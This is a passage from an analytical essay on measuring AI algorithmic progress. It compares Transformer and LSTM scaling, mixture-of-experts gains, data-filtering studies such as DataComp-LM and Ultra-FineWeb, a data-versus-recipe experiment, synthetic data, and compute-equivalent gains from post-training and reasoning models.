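A 25% error is plausible because it amounts to a change of only 0.0065 in the LSTM's exponent. An independent study of Transformers that divided text into tokens the same way but used slightly different data found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106. That spread is more than half the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents. Some of its causes, such as the choice of text, would probably move both exponents in the same direction, so the difference between them may be more reliable than either one.

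Varying the floor from 1.6 to 2.2 affected the total much less than changing the slope did. Other studies have estimated the floor at between 1.68 and 2.01.

In his Epoch AI review, Ho objects mainly to extending lines from small experiments by a factor of about 100,000, which he calls heroic. He adds that the gains might depend on scale differently at larger scales, so lines that diverge at 10^16 FLOP could become parallel at 10^20 FLOP.

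For the LSTM, the extrapolation is even longer than five powers of ten. To estimate how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the researchers must extend the LSTM's line to around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly eight powers of ten beyond the largest LSTM they trained. The true gain is larger than 352 if LSTMs improve more slowly at that scale than the line predicts, and smaller if better settings would make them improve faster.

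Still, Ho accepts much of the argument. He thinks scale dependence and better data both play an important part in the rapid measured progress. He also acknowledges that statistical estimates like his own tend to assume gains don't depend on scale, while direct comparisons of models have too little good data to detect such dependence reliably. The experiments strongly support the claim that the Transformer's advantage grows over the range where researchers trained both architectures, but the evidence for a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets is much weaker.

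### One series of models, two rates of progress

If gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the method used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, given more compute each year but otherwise unchanged. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but by 0% relative to a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token.

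The exponents explain the difference. The advantage over the LSTM grows as the 0.39 power of the Transformer's compute, so increasing compute about 3.5 times a year is enough to raise the advantage by 63% a year. The researchers assume that the advantage over a dense Transformer is always a factor of 2, so it does not grow with compute.

So a yearly rate based on comparisons with an old method measures how far someone who kept using that method would have fallen behind, not how much better this year's methods are than last year's. In the example, a forecaster comparing against LSTMs could observe gains of 63% a year for a decade without anyone improving the recipe.

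The 0% is less secure than it looks, because it relies on the assumption of a constant twofold gain.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of a Transformer's layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters but use only a few of them, called the active parameters, for each token.

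Gundlach and colleagues did not test this design, because it is hard to train well at small scale. Instead, they used earlier studies to estimate a gain of at most 2. One study reported slightly less than 2, another reported substantially less, and a third reported more but lacked a controlled comparison at equal compute.

Some evidence suggests that 2 is too low for recent models. Forethought cites one study that estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute, so the first study's gain must be below 7 at 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates therefore differ by at least a factor of about three at the same scale, which leaves the size of the gain very uncertain.

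MIT FutureTech, the researchers' own group, published a post about the paper titled *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. A reader's comment on the post explains how other comparisons could miss part of the gain. With equal training compute, a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model do best with very different numbers of active parameters and of tokens per active parameter. A researcher who tunes the dense model and then uses the same settings for the mixture-of-experts model will underestimate the benefit. Weak baselines cause the opposite error with optimizers, making the gain look larger than it is.

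A gain of 7 instead of 2 would raise the reconstructed total at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP from 3,360 to almost 12,000. But that total covers the years up to 2023, when developers mostly did not have the techniques behind the larger gain. Gundlach and colleagues note that better ways to increase the number of experts came after the period they studied. The larger estimates are therefore more relevant to progress since 2023, and they imply that the advantage of newer models over dense Transformers has increased as compute budgets have grown.

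### Whether a regression could separate the effects

Byrnes argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of scale dependence. In a simplified example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. He argues that Ho and colleagues' method would record an extra tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, or about 39% a year (he writes 50%), even though the algorithms stayed the same.

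One objection is that the regression does not compare each new model with an LSTM. If many later models are no better than earlier ones with similar compute, the regression should show no progress.

This is right for the years after the switch in Byrnes's example. All the models from 2018 to 2025 lie on one line, so a regression on those models alone would recover the Transformer's slope and a zero rate of progress. The problem arises when the data also include LSTMs and the formula allows only one slope for both architectures.

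The fitted lines can show how large the distortion might be. Suppose developers trained LSTMs with 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP in an early year and Transformers with 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP in a later one. A regression with a common slope and a separate level for each year would estimate a slope of 0.080, halfway between the slopes of the two fitted lines, and a gain of about 90-fold for the later year. But on the fitted lines, the Transformer's advantage is only about 15-fold at 10^16 FLOP and about 3,200-fold at 10^22.

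More dates at each scale help. If the later year also includes Transformers trained with 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP, the estimated gain falls to about 16. This is a reasonable estimate for small models, but it provides almost no information about the gain at 10^22 FLOP. Estimating that gain would require LSTMs trained at a similar scale, and developers had little reason to train them once Transformers were available.

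The formula must also let the slope change. Some versions of Ho and colleagues' formula let it change and predicted almost as well as the version with a constant rate, so their dataset could not show whether progress depends on scale. A more direct check would be to estimate the rate separately for models with little compute and models with a lot. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, progress over the whole period should be much slower for the models with little compute.

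The objection weakens Byrnes's claim that the eight-month figure is mostly an artifact, because comparisons at equal compute can detect real progress. But it does not justify treating the 22,000-fold total as a saving available at every scale.

Scale dependence also does not easily explain more recent progress. In his Epoch AI review, Ho observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. An advantage that grows only with compute would have stayed almost the same. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

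## Experiments on training data, alone and combined with model recipes

The ablations and scaling experiments described so far changed the model recipe and kept the training text the same. Gundlach and colleagues allowed a factor of at most 3 for better data, which they took from other research and considered highly uncertain. To measure the contribution of data directly, researchers fix the recipe and the compute and change the text.

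### How developers select training text

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Raw pages are full of menus, advertisements, spam and copies of other pages, so developers process them in several steps. A program extracts the readable text from each page's code. Rule-based filters then discard documents that show simple signs of low quality, such as too many repeated lines or too few common English words like "the" and "of". Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so that developers don't waste compute training the model on the same passage repeatedly.

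Classifier filtering is more selective. The developer trains a small classifier on examples of good text and ordinary web text, uses it to score every remaining document, and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Some developers then mix the filtered text with other sources, such as Wikipedia, books and computer code, in proportions they choose. They may also have a language model rephrase documents, for example turning a messy web page into a clear explanation or a list of questions and answers.

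Filtering discards most of the text in a web crawl. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied two well-known filtering procedures to a sample of Common Crawl. The rules used to build RefinedWeb, a public dataset, kept 13% of the tokens. The DCLM-Baseline procedure, which adds deduplication and a classifier, kept 2.1%.

### Why loss is a poor yardstick for data

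Loss depends on the text as well as the model. A model trained and tested on repetitive product listings can reach a very low loss because the next word is easy to guess. A model trained on textbooks may be more capable and still have a higher loss on its own held-out text. The floor E also differs from one dataset to another.

Testing every model on the same text removes part of the problem. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that loss on the company's main test set fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for recent models. But a fixed test text favours training data that resembles it, so adding Wikipedia articles to the training data can sharply improve results on WikiText. Zvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers also use different tokenizers (programs that divide text into tokens) and training methods,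 which makes their losses hard to compare.

Whether a filter appears to help can depend on whether it is judged by loss or by benchmark scores. Mohri and colleagues cite a study by Saada and colleagues (2025) in which filtering with a quality classifier could improve benchmark scores without lowering the loss on supposedly high-quality text. Most studies of training data therefore rely on benchmarks, although the scores are noisier and training on text that resembles the tests raises them. These studies' results are in different units from Gundlach and colleagues' gains, which come from loss.

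### DataComp-LM

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) introduced a standard way to compare datasets. It provides a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixes the model and training recipe at each of five scales, so that researchers change only the training text. The scales range from a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens (2 × 10^19 FLOP) to one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens (1.1 × 10^22 FLOP).

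Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments. Their main score averages 22 tests, rescaled so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

| Choice | Weaker option | Stronger option | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Common Crawl's own extracted text: 20.7 | A program called trafilatura: 24.5 | 1.4 billion |
| Existing public dataset | C4: 34.2 | RefinedWeb: 36.9 | 6.9 billion |
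| Classifier | RefinedWeb procedure without one: 27.5 | fastText classifier added: 30.2 | 1.4 billion |
| Good examples for the classifier | Wikipedia: 35.7 | Instructions and explanations: 41.0 | 6.9 billion |
| Share of documents kept | 20%: 38.7 | 10%: 41.0 | 6.9 billion |

The fastText classifier looks only at words and pairs of words, but it did better than more elaborate methods, including asking a language model whether a document would be useful (28.6). The choice of good examples mattered even more, and the best came from a collection of instructions with answers and a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

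Such text resembles the question-and-answer format of many benchmarks, which may explain part of its advantage. Leaked test questions probably don't contribute, because when Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU, the score on that test rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7.

Improvements to data also interact. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and other curated sources raised the score by 2.2 points for C4 and 1.4 points for RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 points for DCLM-Baseline, the dataset that Li and colleagues built with their best filter. Adding the gain from mixing, measured on C4, to the gain from filtering would therefore overestimate the gain from doing both.

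#### From scores to compute

Gundlach and colleagues read the study as claiming a tenfold efficiency gain for DCLM-Baseline. They add that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP.

Li and colleagues emphasize that their 7-billion-parameter model scored 64% on MMLU, against 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train. The recipes also differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of data. Meta trained Llama on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, while Li and colleagues used fewer than 400. Training a small model for so long means it takes less compute to run than a larger model with the same score, but more compute to train.

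A cleaner estimate comes from two datasets tested with the same model and recipe. After training on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, the model scored 44.1 on the main measure and 38.3 on MMLU. After 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a strong filtered dataset also from 2024, it scored 41.9 and 37.3. DCLM-Baseline gave better results with half the compute, so it improved compute efficiency more than twofold over FineWeb-Edu. A tenfold gain over much older datasets is therefore plausible, but this comparison does not establish it.

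Ten data-selection methods ranked similarly at different scales. Scores at the smallest scale correlated at 0.84 with scores in runs that used almost 300 times as much compute. But at every scale the pool contained about 57 times as many tokens as the run needed, so even a filter that kept only 2% left enough for one pass. The experiments therefore show little about what happens when good text runs out.

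### Ultra-FineWeb

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Ultra-FineWeb* that testing a candidate dataset by training a billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 GPU-hours. They instead took a nearly finished model, trained it on another 10 billion tokens, 30% of which came from the candidate dataset, and measured how much it improved. This took about 110 GPU-hours. They used the method to choose examples for a fastText classifier, then used the classifier to filter FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens, down to about 1 trillion English tokens.

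To check the result, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each of three datasets.

| Training text | Average of nine English tests | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 42.3 | 59.2 | 42.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 44.6 | 70.0 | 42.2 |
| Ultra-FineWeb | 45.9 | 70.6 | 42.8 |

Wang and colleagues did not convert these scores to a compute-equivalent gain, which would depend heavily on the test. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a model trained on the original FineWeb would need far more compute to catch up. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, FineWeb is slightly ahead.

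Their forecast for a larger model varies just as much between tests. From models with at most 0.8 billion parameters, they predicted how Ultra-FineWeb would affect a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens. The predicted score rose from 26% to 59% on a mathematics test but stayed at 85% on a programming test. They did not train the larger model to check these predictions.

Repeated filtering soon stopped helping. A third round of retraining the classifier on its own selections gave an average score of 45.7, down from 45.9 in the second round. Wang and colleagues also note that rankings can change with the length of training. At 8 billion training tokens, FineWeb-Edu beats FineWeb on HellaSwag, but at 380 billion, FineWeb is ahead on that test and several others.

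### What data pruning could achieve in theory

Good data selection might do more than shift the curve of loss against data to the left. In a power law, each halving of the part of the loss that comes from limited data requires multiplying the amount of data by the same factor. That factor is about 12 with the Chinchilla formula's exponent of 0.28.

Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding by Sorscher and colleagues (2022) that the law can become exponential if developers prune the data, removing the least useful examples according to the right measure of usefulness. Under an exponential law, each halving requires adding a fixed amount of data instead of multiplying the data by a fixed factor. The saving over unpruned data would then grow without limit as training runs became larger.

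This depends on having a measure that ranks examples correctly and a pool large enough to keep supplying useful ones. Gundlach and colleagues observe that in practice most datasets differ only moderately on evaluations. For ordinary web filters, the best evidence suggests that the gain shrinks with scale.

### Why filters lose value as compute grows

Mohri and colleagues asked which version of Common Crawl would give the best model with unlimited compute. They could not train on the whole archive, so they took a random sample of 670 million tokens and applied five filters to it. On the full sample and each filtered version, they trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time and looked for the lowest loss. They measured loss on three fixed sets of relatively clean text, which should favour the filtered datasets if anything.

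The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough, reaching a loss of 3.37 for a model with a billion parameters. The gain also depended on model size. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely to do better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions, however long it trained.

Much of this is due to repetition. A strict filter leaves so little text that a long training run must go over it many times. The figures below are for a run of 10 billion tokens.

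| Version of the sample | Tokens available | Passes through the text |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 670 million | 15 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 87 million | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 14 million | 710 |

A model learns less from each further pass through the same text. Mohri and colleagues cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who found diminishing returns after about four passes. Eventually, the model learns more from mediocre text it has seen less often than from another pass through the best text.

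The other part of the explanation is capacity. A small model has to spend some of its few parameters on the patterns in bad text, while a large one can learn them without giving up anything useful. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model of rank r, which can represent at most r independent patterns. Under their assumptions, its lowest possible error is

noise + the sum of σ_j² over all patterns j > r

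where σ_j measures the importance of pattern j, and the patterns run from most to least important. If r is smaller than the number of patterns, some useful ones may be left out. If r is large enough, the sum is zero and the junk does no harm.

They tested the idea by adding web documents with their words in random order. The additions made the smallest model worse. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with them than with the original sample alone, except with the largest addition, which was eight times the size of the sample. A model can still learn from a shuffled document that "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together.

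#### How much compute it takes

The training needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises quickly with the amount of text available. For a model with a billion parameters, training on unfiltered text overtook training on RefinedWeb after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. A pool 15 times as large required about 150 times as much training.

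Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the full 240 trillion tokens would beat the RefinedWeb selection at around 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP they cite for the largest current training runs. Their two extrapolation methods give similar answers, but the full pool is 24,000 times larger than any they tested, so the threshold could easily be wrong by a large factor.

Filtering therefore still helps at today's compute budgets, but the best filter probably becomes looser as compute grows. A model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 per parameter. If it trained only on DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens, it would need more than five passes.

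Forethought cites the paper as evidence that some gains shrink as compute grows, unlike the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. A filter's compute-equivalent gain over raw text starts above 1, falls to 1 at the crossing point and then drops below 1. The crossing point also depends on how much raw text exists, so a developer with more of it can keep filtering strictly at higher compute.

Mohri and colleagues trained only dense models, used no synthetic data, and measured results mainly by loss. If quality filters can improve benchmark scores without lowering loss, as Saada and colleagues found, filtering may still improve those scores past the point where it stops reducing loss.

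### Old and new recipes on old and new data

Published models rarely show whether progress came from data or from the recipe, because developers usually change both. The online exchange *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* discusses why DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher outperforms the 2023 Pythia and Cerebras models. One participant saw this as slight evidence for data over algorithms. Another thought the later teams had made no obvious mistake but were behind where DeepMind had been in 2021, which leaves open whether they lagged in data or methods.

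In September 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast published *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, an experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han that varied model recipes and training data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public corpus (collection of training text). The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb.

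They trained models at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. For each combination of recipe and corpus, they tried several model sizes and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from that corpus. Loss is a sound measure here because each comparison stays within one dataset. Every run used the same tokenizer, context length and batch size. They tuned the learning rate at five combinations of model size and data and fitted a rule for the rest, except for OLMo-2, whose developers had published suitable values.

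They compared the finished models on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. For each newer recipe or corpus, they found the smallest compute budget at which it reached the older one's score. At 10^19 FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes.

### Whether the two gains multiply

Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, meaning that a better recipe helps about as much with old data as with new. They base this on a separate grid of 49 models, one for each pairing of seven recipes with seven corpora, trained with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They fitted the formula

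score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus

and found that it explains 88% of the variance in OLMES scores. The 88% is therefore a measure of how well an additive formula fits scores at a single budget. It does not mean that data accounts for 88% of progress, or that the gains are 88% independent. The other 12% includes both interactions and noise, and because they trained only one model for each pairing, they cannot tell how much is which.

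Effects that add in score can multiply in compute. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds b points to the score, whatever the recipe and corpus. A change that adds m points is then worth a factor of 10^(m/b). If a better recipe adds m points and a better corpus adds d points, the two together are worth

10^((m + d)/b) = 10^(m/b) × 10^(d/b)

which is the product of their separate gains. On this assumption, the gains of 12.0 and 3.7 combine to about 44 over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

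However, Patel and Han also measured the combined gain directly, by comparing the 2019 recipe and corpus with those from 2025, and the result was much smaller.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Factor a year (one standard deviation either way) | Factor over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) | 3.7 |
| Data | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) | 12.0 |
| Product of the two | 1.9 | 44 |
| Both changed together | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | about 15 |

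The measured combined gain is about a third of the product of the separate gains. If both separate gains start from the 2019 pairing, the 2025 recipe saves a factor of 3.7 with the old data but only about 1.25 (15/12) with the improved data. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among components of the Transformer.

An invented example shows how this is compatible with a good additive fit. An old recipe scores 30 with old data and 40 with new data, while a new recipe scores 35 with the old data and 42 with the new. The new recipe adds five points with the old data but only two with the new, yet an additive formula explains 97% of the variance in the four scores. If a tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, the new recipe alone matches a 3.2-fold increase in compute and the new data alone matches a 10-fold increase. Multiplying these gains gives 32, but the combined gain is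 only 16-fold.

The two results also come from different comparisons. The grid compares scores at the same compute budget, while a compute-equivalent gain compares the budgets needed to reach the same score. If some combinations improve faster with compute than others, their effects on the score can add at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP even though their compute-equivalent gains don't multiply.

Li and colleagues report that improvements to data are largely independent of training hyperparameters, so a dataset that is better with one set of hyperparameters will probably remain better with another. This form of independence is too weak to show that the gains from data and from a whole recipe multiply.

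The measured 15 is the better estimate of the combined gain because it doesn't assume the separate gains are independent. The difference between 15 and 44 is larger than the reported margins of error, but those margins leave out much of the uncertainty from tuning. The experiment is also too small to show whether larger runs would have a similar shortfall.

### What the small runs leave out

A run of 10^19 FLOP is about 50 million times smaller than the largest runs that Mohri and colleagues cite. Patel and Han stress that their results, especially the comparison between data and recipes, may not hold at the larger scale.

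They think the value of many recipe improvements is in making large runs possible. Training can become unstable or run out of memory as models, contexts and clusters grow. A change that prevents this may save almost no compute in a small run that would have worked anyway. OLMo-2's extra normalization, for example, may matter much more in large models. Grouped-query attention, a technique in Llama 3 that reduces the memory needed to generate text, does not appear as a training gain in their study. They also did not test better tokenizers.

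The factor of 12.0 for data could become larger or smaller as compute grows. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less in large models, as Mohri and colleagues found. But Patel and Han's own runs were too short to reveal the harm from repeating data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 FLOP covers about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText, with 9 billion, would last for a full run. In a much larger run, a developer would have to repeat OpenWebText many times, and a modern corpus would gain an advantage from its size.

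The choice of benchmark also affects the result. The Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and code, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such text does little to improve scores on English multiple-choice questions. A programming test might have ranked the two differently. OLMES favors Ultra-FineWeb because it is similar to the tests that Wang and colleagues used to evaluate that dataset, so some of the gain of 12.0 probably reflects a closer match between the training text and the questions.

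A reader of the article objected that Patel and Han should have compared the models by perplexity or a similar measure. Patel and Han had already explained that they could not use loss on a fixed dataset because the training datasets differed. The three test texts that Mohri and colleagues used suggest a partial solution, which is to report loss on several fixed texts alongside the benchmarks. That would show whether data still contributed the larger gain when the measure did not resemble an exam.

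In the latest version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that new datasets such as Ultra-FineWeb could have a larger effect than the threefold differences among older ones.

Patel and Han compare their combined rate of 1.57 times a year with an earlier estimate of about 3 times a year. They attribute the gap to gains that depend on scale, improvements they did not test, and their choice of recipes, corpora and benchmark. The experiment is good evidence that data contributed more than recipes in small runs scored on easy questions, but it does not set an upper limit on the overall rate.

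### Whether data progress is algorithmic progress

A year earlier, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed almost the same experiment in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) and bet that most of the gain would come from data. He argues that forecasters should count compute, algorithms and data separately, because the term "algorithmic progress" suggests a stream of clever inventions that he hasn't seen in his own experience in the field.

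His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, and especially to text closer to the skills that benchmarks measure. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. A student who has prepared for an exam since childhood will do better than an equally gifted one who has never seen anything like it, but may know less about other things.

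Millidge also cites how much companies spend on data. Surge AI and Scale AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, much of it from AI companies. This shows that developers value the data, but not how much compute it saves them.

He still sees a role for algorithms. He names reinforcement learning as a major exception, though he notes that it also depends on good data, and he expected changes such as the Muon optimizer to contribute more in future. Patel and Han's experiment supports his bet for small models trained on filtered web text. It does not test his comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2, where much of the difference may come from synthetic data and material that experts wrote for particular tasks.

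#### Better algorithms for producing data

The opposing view is that better data is largely a product of better algorithms. All of the text in Ultra-FineWeb was already in FineWeb. Its advantage comes from a classifier, a way to test candidate datasets with less compute, and many experiments. DataComp-LM's best dataset was likewise developed from a public archive through hundreds of training runs.

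This is a good argument for counting data selection as software progress. Learning how to pick the best trillion tokens from a fixed archive is a discovery much like finding a better optimizer. Millidge's distinction still matters for forecasting, since the two kinds of improvement can run out for different reasons. Patel and Han point out that most of their corpora are selections from the same Common Crawl, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve a fixed stock.

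Automated research might speed up this work. Patel and Han report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error, training small models on different datasets and comparing the results. If the ranking of datasets is as stable across scales as Li and colleagues found, these small tests would be informative about larger models, at least until repetition of data becomes important.

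In an earlier essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel argued that how quickly followers catch up is evidence that data drives progress. He writes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and that followers can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, while training tricks are harder to see from outside. This evidence is suggestive at best, because researchers also publish many recipes and move between companies, so followers might catch up quickly even if recipes were the main source of progress.

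#### Synthetic data

Synthetic data, which an existing model writes or rephrases, could produce larger gains than filtering because it adds to the stock of text. It can also concentrate on skills that are rare on the web, such as solving math problems step by step. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case, and he cites Microsoft's Phi models, small models trained heavily on such text, as a good example. But he is not convinced that the gains are large enough to support that case. Some studies try to exclude models trained this way and still find very fast progress.

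DataComp-LM, Ultra-FineWeb, and Patel and Han's experiment compare selections of existing text, so they do not measure gains from synthetic text. Patel and Han suggest testing whether it is better to expand a small, high-quality corpus with synthetic text or to train on it several times. If expansion improves the model more than repetition does, developers could keep filtering strictly at larger compute budgets. Mohri and colleagues expect this to raise the amount of compute at which unfiltered text becomes the better choice.

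Synthetic data raises the same accounting problem as distillation, because a model's training compute does not include the compute used to generate the text. A model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and about 6 per parameter to train on one. If a model with 30 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, it uses about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a model with a billion parameters on that text takes only 6 × 10^21. Counting only the smaller model's training run would leave out ten-elevenths of the total compute.

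## Estimates for gains after pretraining

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions, use tools and reason before it answers. Much of this training now uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and is trained to make the more successful attempts more likely. Forethought thinks that RL on written-out reasoning probably produced the largest single improvement in AI performance of the last few years.

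Post-training is also the worst-measured stage. In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho lists only three estimates of post-training gains. Two give the size of particular improvements, and the third is a yearly rate that Anthropic published without explanation.

Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use after pretraining, so Ho could not work out a growth trend. The few public figures suggest rapid change. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with reinforcement learning (RL) compute equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling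 up post-training on a smaller model.

Many post-training gains also come with more compute at the time of use, which a measure of training compute leaves out.

### Converting an improvement into training compute

Davidson and colleagues made the first broad attempt to estimate these gains in 2023, using other papers' results on fourteen techniques. For most techniques, they looked for a small model with the technique that outperformed a larger model without it, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain.

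Where they had no such pair, they estimated the gain from the relation between compute and scores. One technique improved a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to math problems so that the system can submit the best one. Earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right. Having people check every step of the training solutions raised the system's score by about 8 percentage points. The conversion then runs as follows:

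- With the older kind of verifier, the system scored 52%, and one whose model had about 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 72%.
- A factor of 200 is therefore worth 20 points.
- If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points are worth 200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

Small errors matter in this calculation. If the improvement had been 10 points, the gain would have been 14.

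| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some tests, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on several tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier | Over 26 in math | 0.05% | 200 times |
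| Human feedback on each step for the verifier | About 8 in math | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Agent that explores many attempts at a program | Over 10 in programming | None | 80 times |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Ho summarizes the gain from each technique as usually 5 to 30 times. That range is probably too high for typical tasks, because Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest gain they could find on each benchmark and because, as they note, the inventors of a technique tend to choose tests on which it does well.

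Their second estimate for step-by-step reasoning was much lower than their first. The first used Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size, so extra compute looked less useful and the technique looked more valuable. With a family of models from Anthropic, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests. (On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the conversion gave a meaningless result.) These tests also involved less math, which may explain part of the difference.

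### Trading training compute for compute at the time of use

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, shows how far developers can substitute compute for running a model for compute used to train it. It generates many candidate programs for each problem and submits the most promising. The version with 300 million parameters solved more problems with a million candidates than the 9-billion-parameter version did with a thousand. The larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that the extra candidates helped as much as increasing training compute by a factor of over 100.

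The smaller version generates each candidate with about 31 times less compute, but it needs a thousand times as many candidates, so it uses about 33 times as much compute per problem. If each candidate is 500 tokens long, this extra compute outweighs the saving in training compute after about 230,000 problems.

Someone who wants to solve a few hard problems can treat the hundredfold gain as real, but a company that serves millions of users cannot, and needs separate figures for training compute and compute per answer.

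### The step to reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, 2025) estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match it.

They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The result was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. They repeated the calculation for two sets of competition math problems and for other pairs of models.

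An S-shaped curve makes the result sensitive to small differences near the top of the scale. On the usual curve from 0% to 100%, going from 90% to 95% takes the same multiple of compute as going from 50% to 68%.

Ho and Berg also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model is the older one with some reasoning training. Across these comparisons, the gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x. For Claude, about half of the gain came from the reasoning training and half from longer thinking. On a logarithmic scale, half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2.

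The models trained for reasoning probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, but they use far more compute to produce each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many.

The central estimate has other weaknesses. As in the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, better methods in later GPT models probably make the gain look too small. The pairs are also partly guesswork, since o3 may have been built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. And the gain varies with the task. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning seemed to help little with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken.

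A single gain of 10 times is plausible for math and science questions. The yearly rate would be 10 times if that gain were spread over one year, and 3.2 times a year if spread over two. The measurement gives no reason to prefer either period.

### Anthropic's threefold figure

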